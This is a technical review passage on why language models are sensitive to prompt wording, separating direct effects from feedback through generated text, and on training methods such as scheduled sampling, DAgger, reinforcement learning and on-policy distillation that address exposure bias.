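Researchers who look for forking tokens change a single token that the model has written. A reworded prompt, by contrast, stays in the prefix for the whole answer, and it can affect the result in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the probabilities for each next token, even when the answer so far is word for word the same. The effect of feedback arises because the reworded prompt also changes which tokens the model writes, and those tokens then become part of the prefix.

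A model tends to write out the steps when asked "What is 17 times 24?" and to give a number at once when given "17*24=". When it predicts the first token, the prefixes differ only in the prompt, so any difference in its predictions is a direct effect of the wording. Twenty tokens later, one prefix also contains half a calculation and the other a finished answer. Swapping the prompts at that point, while keeping the generated tokens, would probably change the next prediction little.

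The direct effect of a reworded prompt exists after any text, including text written by a person, but feedback requires a prefix that the model wrote itself. Exposure bias can therefore contribute to prompt sensitivity only through feedback. Statisticians separate such effects with causal mediation analysis, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) summarises. Here, the generated text is the mediator, the effect that passes through it is the natural indirect effect, and the effect through all other pathways is the natural direct effect.

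### The direct effect on one token

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed the direct effect in its purest form, on the first token after the prompt. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the activations that represent two wordings of a prompt at some layer of the network, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of next token $y$. If the activations are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

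$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \;\approx\; \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ lists how fast the log-probability changes with each number in $h$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \times \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the activations are 5 apart, the log-probability changes by at most about 0.5 nats. It doesn't change if the difference in activations is at right angles to the gradient.

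Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, putting each question into 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between wordings grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank too little to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same class together.

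That comparison uses distances measured on different scales. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, and a distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. Activation vectors often get longer from layer to layer, which can increase the distance between them even if their directions become more similar. The expansion is also unreliable for large differences, and a high upper bound allows for a large effect but doesn't show that there is one.

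Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure. For each question, it calculates the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, then averages over questions. If 9 of 12 wordings produce the right answer, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree and the question's score is 0.41. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher score, a correlation they call strong. But each family contained only two or three models, and model size could affect both the bound and the score.

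In a more direct test, they ran a model on one wording and replaced its activations at a chosen layer with those from another wording. In Qwen1.5-4B, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer differed between wordings by an average of 2.49 nats before any replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing activations a quarter of the way through the network reduced the gap to 1.66 nats, and doing so three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This evidence is limited, because a replacement just before the output would copy the other wording's prediction and close the gap in any network.

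Some of the gap is probably expected dependence. Several templates end with "Answer:", after which a single letter is the natural next token, while others end with the last answer option, after which a writer might well begin a sentence. Even a perfect model would therefore give the letter very different probabilities across these templates. This may help explain why the template accounted for more of the variation in the models' raw scores than the question did, except in two small GPT-2 models.

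### Why a changed word does not spread everywhere

A changed word in the prompt affects the rest of the text through attention. Each attention head in every layer distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, studied why many heads put most of this weight on the first token, which is usually a special marker for the beginning of the text. The marker is the same whatever the user types, and later words can't alter its activations because tokens can't attend to later ones. A head that puts most of its weight on the marker therefore has little left for a changed word.

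Let $v_i^{(0)}$ represent token $i$ at the input and $v_j^{(L)}$ represent token $j$ after $L$ layers. Barbero and colleagues derive the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

The left side measures how much token $j$ changes when token $i$ changes slightly. The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a difference, and $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight on each step of a path, summed over heads, plus a term for staying at the same token. If heads move 80 percent of their weight to the marker and the other weights shrink to a fifth of their size, a path with three steps between different tokens contributes only 1/125 as much.

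To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B. The change affected the activations of other tokens much more when they removed the marker. But removing the marker may also have made the model perform worse. When they trained small models with the marker always in first position and then removed it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

The first token received more than 80 percent of the attention, on average, in 46 percent of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent of those in the 70-billion-parameter version and 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter one. According to the researchers, larger models need more of this protection because differences would otherwise spread further in them, so these figures don't prove that larger models are less sensitive to wording. The mechanism also can't limit feedback for long, because once two answers differ by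 a token, that difference enters the first layer at full size.

### Current figures for wording and format

The best-known early figures are from Sclar and colleagues (2023), who varied details such as punctuation and spacing in prompts with worked examples. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap between the best and worst format was 6.4 points over 53 tasks, and the largest was 56.

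*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, compared with the original questions, under the most harmful change of each kind, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

| Model | Typos and spacing inside the text | Extra characters at the start or end | Added personas or phrases | Paraphrase |
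|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos harmed every model, while paraphrases made little difference to any model except GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer. Liu and Chu found that typos also usually moved activations furthest, and paraphrases least. They attribute this to typos breaking words into unusual tokens.

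The prompts asked for only the letter of the answer, so the models had little or no text of their own to condition on. Nearly all of the 6.5-point loss for Claude Opus 4.5 must therefore be a direct effect, and exposure bias can't explain much of it. It is unknown how much of the loss is expected dependence.

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in correctness into variation between questions and variation between wordings of the same question. The second makes up as much as half of the total for some models. But they ran each wording only once. If a model had a 60 percent chance of answering every question correctly, whatever the wording, this method would attribute almost all the variation to wording. They acknowledge that their figure is an upper limit when generation is random. The problem is smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero.

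On harder reasoning questions, wording can matter very little. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models answered 97 to 99 percent of questions from the US law school admission test correctly, whether they were given no special prompt, an expert persona or a prescribed format. These scores were too high for a prompt to raise them much, but a harmful one could still have lowered them.

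### Differences that come from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers mark answers. A common way to mark multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, without having it write an answer. A model that would have written "The correct option is B" may give misleading probabilities to the bare letters. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote an answer and another language model marked it, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

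Average accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. All 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, for 86 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions but for only 52 percent of the harder ones from GPQA. Over the six tests the figure was 73 percent, so wording changed the result for about a quarter of the questions. The study used greedy decoding, which limits sampling noise. Its results are strong evidence against huge swings in accuracy, but they don't show that a particular answer will stay the same when the wording changes.

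Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, created a similar failure by asking five small models to reason before they answered, while scoring only the first character of each output. An answer that began "The" or "Let" counted as wrong. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 80 percent with four other prompts and 14 percent with this one. Searching the same outputs for a final answer raised accuracy with this prompt to 76 percent, and having the models add a final letter raised it to 81 percent.

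The four other prompts still produced large differences. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral-7B. The gap was 92 points for a DeepSeek reasoning model, but this may be another scoring problem, because such models often start with their reasoning and the program still read only the first character.

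### Measuring noise and the direct effect

To separate the two effects, an experimenter should start by running one prompt many times. Two batches of answers to the same prompt will differ by chance, so a difference between two prompts means little unless it is clearly larger than that. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a study with one answer per prompt can mistake this noise for an effect of wording. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests at least 20 to 30 answers per prompt as a rule of thumb. But a model can give stable answers to each prompt and still be sensitive to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), repeating a prompt gave highly stable results, yet small changes in wording greatly altered which genes some models selected from a table.

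The next measurement holds the answer fixed. The experimenter takes an existing text, puts it after each prompt in turn, and compares the next-token distributions at every position. Let $Q_x$ be the distribution of whole answers to prompt $x$, and $q$ the distribution of the next token. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_x \,\|\, Q_{x'}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim Q_x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})\big)$$

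Every term compares the two prompts after the same earlier text $y_{<t}$. If the fixed texts are a random sample of answers to $x$, the average of their sums estimates the divergence between whole outputs. Texts from another source give a different average. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes POSIX, a sensitivity index that also uses changes in likelihood between prompts with the same intent.

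The summed divergence doesn't show how much the changed tokens affect the rest of the answer. Suppose a model always begins its answer with "Let" or "The", and chooses "Let" 70 percent of the time after one prompt and 40 percent after the other. Suppose also that "Let" always leads to a right answer, "The" always leads to a wrong one, and the prompt has no direct effect after the first token. The divergence is 0.18 nats at the first token and zero at every later one, but accuracy differs by 30 percentage points. The prompt directly changes only the first token's distribution, and feedback from that token produces the difference in accuracy.

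*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed-text scoring, mainly to study whether models distinguish their own messages from other people's. As a control with ordinary words, the researchers put the same short description after two framing sentences that differed in one word, such as "The following is the hospital's record:" and "The following is the school's record:". For 32 such pairs and 75 descriptions, they computed the KL divergence between the predictions at each position. They then took the median over positions, which gives a typical effect but not the total in the chain rule.

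They also measured how long the difference in activations lasted. In Qwen3.8-27B, the part of the difference common to different descriptions was 39 percent as large in the last third of the text as in the first. For small differences, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference in activations, so the corresponding effect on predictions might fall to roughly 15 percent of its initial size. The descriptions had only about 50 to 65 tokens, so the direct effect of one word can fade quickly when the text after it stays the same. In free generation, the later text can change too, and a token that changes early can make the difference persist.

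### Moving generated tokens between prompts

To measure feedback, the experimenter first generates answers freely from both prompts and compares their accuracy. The experimenter then places the first $k$ tokens of answers written under one prompt after the other prompt and lets the model continue. The copied tokens belong in the model's own turn, not in the user's message. Li and colleagues found that, in 13 of 25 models, activations distinguished a message in the model's own turn from the same text in a user or system message.

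Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this method to study hints. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, after the same question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations from each starting point. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences.

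The hint can clearly have an effect through text, but the size of the rise is hard to interpret because every chosen chain ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning that ends in B tends to lead to B again, with or without a hint. The experimenter can avoid this bias by moving openings chosen at random from all the answers, right and wrong. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated direct and indirect effects for the same kind of hint and also found that the reasoning had a significant effect when it didn't mention the hint.

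The moved text should also be something the model could plausibly have written after the new prompt. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences, or sentences from a different context, had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model itself produced at that point. Fixed-text scoring can check this. If an opening is 20 nats less likely under the new prompt than under the original, the model would practically never write it there.

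Here is an invented example with 100 answers in each row:

| Prompt in place | Prompt under which the model wrote the first 50 tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | 70% |
| Worse | Worse | 40% |
| Worse | Better | 65% |
| Better | Worse | 50% |

Replacing the worse prompt's openings with the better prompt's raises accuracy from 40 to 65 percent, so the first 50 generated tokens account for 25 points of the 30-point gap between the prompts. The other 5 points depend on which prompt remains in place, including its influence on tokens after the 50th, which can produce feedback of their own. The reverse swap lowers accuracy under the better prompt by only 20 points. The two estimates can differ because an opening may matter more after one prompt than after the other.

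The result also depends on $k$, the number of tokens moved. The method attributes none of the effect to feedback when no tokens are moved, and all of it when the whole answer is moved. The experimenter should therefore try several values of $k$ and check that the moved opening doesn't already contain the final answer.

The standard error of the 30-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} \approx 0.067$$

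or about 7 points, which gives a 95 percent interval from 17 to 43. The remaining 5 points have a similar standard error, so they could easily be chance. Reducing that error to 2 points would take about 1,100 answers per row. The share that travels through the text, 25 out of 30 or 83 percent, has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. These figures assume a different opening for each answer. A hundred continuations of one opening would show what that opening does, but not what openings under that prompt do on average.

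### From feedback to exposure bias

As with forking tokens, a perfect model could show the same 25-point effect, so the experimenter has to compare the model's continuations with real continuations of the same openings. Suppose an oracle, also working under the worse prompt, is right 65 percent of the time after the better openings and 61 percent after the worse ones. The openings then change accuracy by 4 points for the oracle and 25 for the model, an excess of 21 points. The oracle should represent the writers whose text the model is supposed to reproduce. A much stronger problem-solver would recover from bad openings that those writers would not, so using one would overstate the excess.

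Even those 21 points may not be due to exposure bias, because the model might be equally poor at continuing openings that people wrote. To check, the experimenter can make the comparison behind EB-C and %ExAccErr separately for each prompt, using openings from human-written answers to that prompt.

| Prompt | Error after real openings | Error after the model's own openings |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.30 nats | 0.32 nats |
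| Worse | 0.30 nats | 0.45 nats |

With these invented errors, an opening written by the model adds 0.02 nats to its error under the better prompt and 0.15 under the worse one, so exposure bias could account for part of the gap in accuracy. If the error under the worse prompt were 0.45 nats after both real and model-written openings, the prompt would be making the model worse at continuing any text, and exposure bias would not explain the gap. The comparison requires real answers to both wordings, but a typical test set has only one wording of each question.

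## Training models on their own outputs

If a model predicts worse after its own text than after real text, an obvious remedy is to train it on its own text. In real text, the next token serves as the training target at every position, but nobody has written a correct continuation for text the model has just generated. The methods below differ in how they set the target.

| Method | Prefix during training | Source of the training signal |
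|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Real text | The next token of that text |
| Scheduled sampling | A mixture of real and predicted tokens | The next token of the real text |
| DAgger | The learner's own actions | An expert's choice in the same situation |
| Sequence-level reinforcement learning | The model's own text | A score for the whole output |
| On-policy distillation | The student's own text | A teacher model's next-token probabilities |
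| Error-and-correction data | Text that contains a mistake | A written correction |
| Erase-and-rewrite | The model's own text, without deleted segments | A score for the finished output |

### Scheduled sampling

In scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, a random draw at each position decides whether the model sees the real previous token or one it has predicted itself. The target is the next token of the original text in both cases. The probability $\epsilon$ of using the real token falls during training, for example according to

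$$\epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

where $i$ counts the training steps and $k$ sets the pace. If $k$ is 1,000, the model sees the real token 99.9 percent of the time at the start and half the time after about 6,900 steps.

Scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score on image captioning from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues used it in their winning entry to a 2015 captioning competition. Training only on the model's own tokens from the start reduced the score to 11.2. Replacing real tokens with random words instead of predictions gave 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from training on any kind of damaged prefix. Scheduled sampling also improved a model that analyses the grammar of sentences, but Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch or made the model memorise less of a small training set.

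Scheduled sampling can train a model to produce a word that doesn't fit what it has written so far. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a training sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again. In their tests, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score for translation from 17.7 to 20.1 but lowered the score for summarisation from 13.0 to 12.2.

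Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the problem remains even with unlimited data. For texts of two tokens, he wrote the objective as

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_1} \| Q_{x_1}) + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_2|z} \| Q_{x_2|z}) + (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_2} \| Q_{x_2|z})$$

where $P$ is the distribution of real text, $Q$ is the model's, and $z$ is the first token in the prefix. The last term covers the cases where the model supplied that token. Its target is $P_{x_2}$, the distribution of second tokens over the whole data, because a first token drawn by the model carries no information about which real text the target comes from.

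Suppose the data contain only "hot tea" and "cold milk", equally often. After a real "hot", the target is always "tea". After a "hot" that the model supplied, the target is "tea" or "milk" with equal probability. Once the model has learned the right probabilities for the first token, its best prediction for the second is

$$Q(x_2 \mid z) = \epsilon\, P(x_2 \mid z) + (1-\epsilon)\, P(x_2)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the model follows "hot" with "tea" only 75 percent of the time, so a quarter of its outputs are "hot milk" or "cold tea". With $\epsilon$ at zero, its second word doesn't depend on the first.

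The total variation distance between continuations of "hot" and "cold" is 1 in the data, but 0.5 in the first of these models and 0 in the second. Scheduled sampling can therefore make a model's output depend less on its opening than real text does. The model recovers from a wrong word by giving less weight to all earlier words, including the right ones. Huszár suspected that the good captioning results came from stopping training before the model reached this optimum. Lamb and colleagues accepted his objection and trained a second network to make the model's behaviour during training and generation more similar.

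### DAgger and the value of an expert

An expert who could see "I took a walk" would end the sentence there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell built a method on this kind of correction in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the steps of each round $t$ as

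$$\pi_t = \beta_t \pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\hat\pi_t \qquad \mathcal{D} \leftarrow \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_t \qquad \hat\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}} \ell\big(\pi(s), \pi^*(s)\big)$$

In each round of DAgger, a mixture of the expert $\pi^*$ and the learner $\hat\pi_t$ acts, and the software records the situations $\mathcal{D}_t$ that they reach. The expert labels each situation with the right action, and the learner trains on the labelled situations from all rounds so far. The expert's share of control, $\beta_t$, shrinks so that its average over the rounds approaches zero. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the guarantees do not require pooling all the data. They hold for any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested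 DAgger on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

How much this helps depends on how costly a single mistake is. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter

$$\mu = \max_{s,a}\,\big(V(s, \pi^*(s)) - V(s,a)\big)_+$$

where $V(s,a)$ is the expected future score if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the expert then takes over, and the subscript means that negative differences count as zero. A clumsy word in a story has a small $\mu$, since a good writer can continue from it. Entering the wrong arm in the path-star task costs the whole score, because even an expert can't get back.

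For a deterministic expert, DAgger's regret is at most about $\mu T \log|\Pi|/n$, with $T$ steps, $n$ rounds and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. The older analysis of plain imitation gives a bound of $T^2\log|\Pi|/n$ when every step can earn a point. With 100 steps and $\mu = 2$, DAgger's bound is 50 times smaller. But Foster and colleagues' bound for ordinary next-token training is also proportional to $T$ here, so an interactive expert has no general advantage over next-token training, though it can help in some cases, such as when the learner has separate parameters for every step.

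The other obstacle was the practical difficulty of getting expert labels. A 500-token answer would need 500 of them, and Ranzato and colleagues considered it generally intractable to compute the best next word after an arbitrary prefix.

### Reinforcement learning on whole outputs

Ranzato and colleagues avoided labelling individual tokens by scoring the finished text. They used REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes a complete output and receives a reward $r$, in their case its word overlap with a reference text. If $o_t$ is the vector of scores that the network turns into next-token probabilities $p$, the gradient of the loss is

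$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} = (r - b_t)\,\big(p - \mathbf{1}_{w_t}\big)$$

Here $b_t$ is an estimate of the average reward, and $\mathbf{1}_{w_t}$ is 1 for the token the model chose and 0 for all others. Without the factor $r - b_t$, this would be the gradient for teacher forcing with the chosen token as the target. The update therefore makes the chosen tokens more likely when the output scores above average and less likely when it scores below.

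REINFORCE failed when it started from random choices among about 10,000 words. Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, starts with teacher forcing instead. It then applies reinforcement learning to the last two or three tokens of each text and extends this stretch backwards until it covers the whole output. MIXER raised the translation score from 17.7 to 20.7 and the summarisation score from 13.0 to 16.2.

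These gains reflect two changes, since MIXER trains on the model's own prefixes and also optimises the score used in the test. In translation, scheduled sampling produced most of the gain without any reward. In summarisation, where the usual metric was ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, the choice of reward mattered. A model rewarded for ROUGE scored only 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of teacher forcing. But a model rewarded for BLEU improved on both measures, so the benefit was not always specific to the reward.

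Current reasoning models use the same principle with automatically checked answers. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to one question, and each answer receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and get 1 point each, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. An answer that contains a mistake and then corrects it gets the full reward, so the method can reinforce recovery without anyone labelling the mistake.

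*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, a US competition with 30 problems, GRPO raised average accuracy from 21.5 to 39.9 percent. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 46.7 to 63.3 percent. This share would not have risen if training had only concentrated the model on solutions it already found often.

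An increase like this does not measure how much exposure bias the model had before. Most people can't solve AIME problems, so a perfect model of human text would often get them wrong, and rewarding correct answers would improve its accuracy too. The method also requires a reward that developers can trust.

### On-policy distillation

Using a strong language model as the expert makes it practical to label every token. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position of that answer in one parallel pass. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

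Suppose a student model calculating 17 × 24 has written "4" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1" and 0.4 to "0" as the next digit. It samples "1" and produces 418. The correct answer is 408, and the teacher model assigns 0.05 to "1" and 0.95 to "0". The KL divergence from student to teacher at this digit is 1.1 nats, and training reduces it by shifting probability to "0". Reinforcement learning would instead give the whole answer a single low score. The student is also trained to match the teacher's predictions for what follows the wrong digit, which may or may not correct the error.

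Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, write the objectives of ordinary and on-policy distillation as

$$J_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{teacher}}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{student}}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the next-token distributions of the teacher and the student after prefix $s$. Both the source of the prefixes and the direction of the divergence differ. By the chain rule, the on-policy objective, summed over positions, equals the KL divergence from the student's whole outputs to the teacher's.

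This objective gives far more weight to recovery than teacher forcing does. In the two-state example, where the model leaves normal text and returns to it with a probability of 0.01 per token in each direction, failure to recover made up less than 2 percent of the excess loss under teacher forcing, because abnormal prefixes are rare in real text. In the model's own long outputs, half of the tokens follow an abnormal prefix. If the teacher assigns recovery its true probability of 0.5, the on-policy loss is 0.34 nats per token, and failure to recover accounts for 94 percent of it.

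The direction of the divergence matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Huszár explains that minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ leads a limited model to cover everything in the data, even at the cost of producing things that never occur there. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ leads it to avoid unlikely outputs, even at the cost of leaving out some good ones. Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 and a bad token 0.01, and the student can learn only one of two distributions:

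| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | KL from teacher to student | KL from student to teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The usual direction favours the second student, which picks the bad token 30 percent of the time, while the reverse direction favours the first, which rarely makes a mistake but hardly ever uses the second good token. The reverse direction can therefore reduce diversity when the student has limited capacity. A student that could match the teacher exactly would reach the same optimum under either direction.

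### Gains from GKD, MiniLLM and later methods

Two methods published in 2024, GKD (Agarwal and colleagues) and MiniLLM (Gu and colleagues), established on-policy distillation for language models. Dhakal and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary distillation and DistillLens on their smallest GPT-2 student. They scored each method by the overlap between the student's outputs and reference answers, averaged over five test sets.

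| Method | Who wrote the training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | Not the student | 17.20 |
| Ordinary distillation, reverse KL | Not the student | 17.56 |
| GKD | The student | 17.51 |
| MiniLLM | The student | 21.32 |
| DistillLens | Not the student | 21.12 |
| DistillLens with MiniLLM | Mixed | 21.86 |

GKD did no better than training on fixed text with the divergence reversed, and DistillLens nearly matched MiniLLM without using text generated by the student. So in this comparison, training on self-generated prefixes was neither sufficient nor necessary for a large gain. The on-policy methods were also slower to train, because the student has to generate new text throughout.

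Newer models show larger gains. Wang, Yan and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B and tested the student on mathematics. The last row shows their own method, MOTAB. The AIME columns give average accuracy over eight attempts. In speculative knowledge distillation (SKD), the student generates text and the teacher replaces parts to which it assigns too low a probability.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
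|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| SKD | 20.4% | 22.1% | 71.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| MOTAB | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

On-policy distillation improved accuracy by 9 to 14 points over fine-tuning. Some of that gain could come from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than a single target token. On AIME 2025, the student solved 16 of the 30 problems at least once in eight attempts after distillation and 18 after fine-tuning, a slight hint of lower diversity. On AIME 2024, however, it solved 18 after distillation and 15 after fine-tuning.

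The teacher must also process new student text throughout training, which takes a lot of memory. Matching probabilities token by token requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

### Whether the teacher is reliable on student text

The teacher also faces a mismatch, because text by a weaker student may be unlike anything the teacher was trained on. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this reversed exposure bias. The "dual exposure biases" in their title are this bias and the student's ordinary exposure bias.

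In measurements with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a student based on Qwen3-4B, the student consistently gave the tokens it had written a higher probability than the teacher did. For both student and teacher, the divergence between the model's next-token predictions after student-written text and after teacher-written text grew with length.

Neither result shows that the teacher's predictions were poor. If $y$ is a token drawn from the student, then

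$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\big[\log \pi_S(y) - \log \pi_T(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) \ge 0$$

so on average any student gives its own samples a higher log-probability than any teacher that differs from it, even a perfect one. The growing divergence is also to be expected, because predictions after two different texts tend to differ more as the texts move apart. Two answers by the same teacher could show the same pattern and would make a useful baseline.

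Wang, Yan and colleagues also offer a flawed proof that the teacher's predictions become uniform after a badly flawed prefix. The proof sets the joint probability of the prefix and its continuation to zero but keeps the probability of the prefix in the denominator, when both shrink together. If a prefix has a probability of 0.000001 and the prefix with one particular continuation has a probability of 0.0000009, the teacher still assigns that continuation a probability of 90 percent.

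The concern is still reasonable, though the failure may take a different form. The experiments on self-conditioning and snowballing suggest that a model often continues a mistake fluently. A teacher that continues the student's wrong answer in this way would train the student to justify it.

### Backtracking and learning from corrections

MOTAB (Monitoring Trajectories and Backtracking) tries to keep the teacher away from badly flawed prefixes while still giving the student practice with its own mistakes. The student writes one reasoning step at a time, and the teacher rates each step by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the tokens. The step passes if this rating is at least

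$$\gamma = \gamma_0\, e^{-\alpha H}$$

where $H$ is the teacher's entropy, or uncertainty, at that point, and $\gamma_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The threshold is lower where the teacher sees several reasonable ways to continue.

Suppose four steps have ratings of 0.60, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10, and the threshold is 0.20 throughout, so the fourth step fails. The software finds the largest drop in the ratings, at the third step, and checks that the step before it was acceptable. The teacher is given only the first two steps and writes a new solution from the third onwards. The training text consists of all four student steps, a transition such as "However", and the teacher's version.

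The student therefore learns to follow its own mistake with a correction that the teacher wrote after a sound prefix. Wang, Yan and colleagues' objective trains the student to produce the third step, where the problem began, because that step passed, but excludes the failed fourth step.

Such data can improve recovery even with ordinary next-token training. If the training data in the two-state example included enough corrections that one token in 100 followed an abnormal prefix, failure to recover would add 0.016 nats to the average loss instead of 0.00016, which is more than the model's other error adds. Developers would have to exclude the mistakes being corrected from the training targets, or the model would also learn to make them more often.

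With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the Qwen3-4B student averaged 66.6 percent across several accuracy measures after MOTAB training, compared with 59.4 percent for the best alternative. With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, the scores were 77.6 and 75.1 percent. These tests did not compare MOTAB with standard on-policy distillation. A test with the smaller student did, and the two methods scored about the same. MOTAB is designed to prevent harm from an unreliable teacher, so it should have had a clearer advantage if that harm were serious in on-policy distillation. It did avoid the extra memory and shared vocabulary that on-policy distillation requires.

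Wang, Yan and colleagues also trained the student on text that left out its mistakes. Accuracy fell from 34.2 to 32.1 percent on AIME 2024 and from 31.7 to 29.6 percent on AIME 2025. Each figure is based on 240 answers, so each drop amounts to five answers. The student still did much better than after fine-tuning on the teacher's text, when it scored 21.3 and 24.2 percent. Practice at correcting mistakes therefore seems to account for only a small part of the gain.

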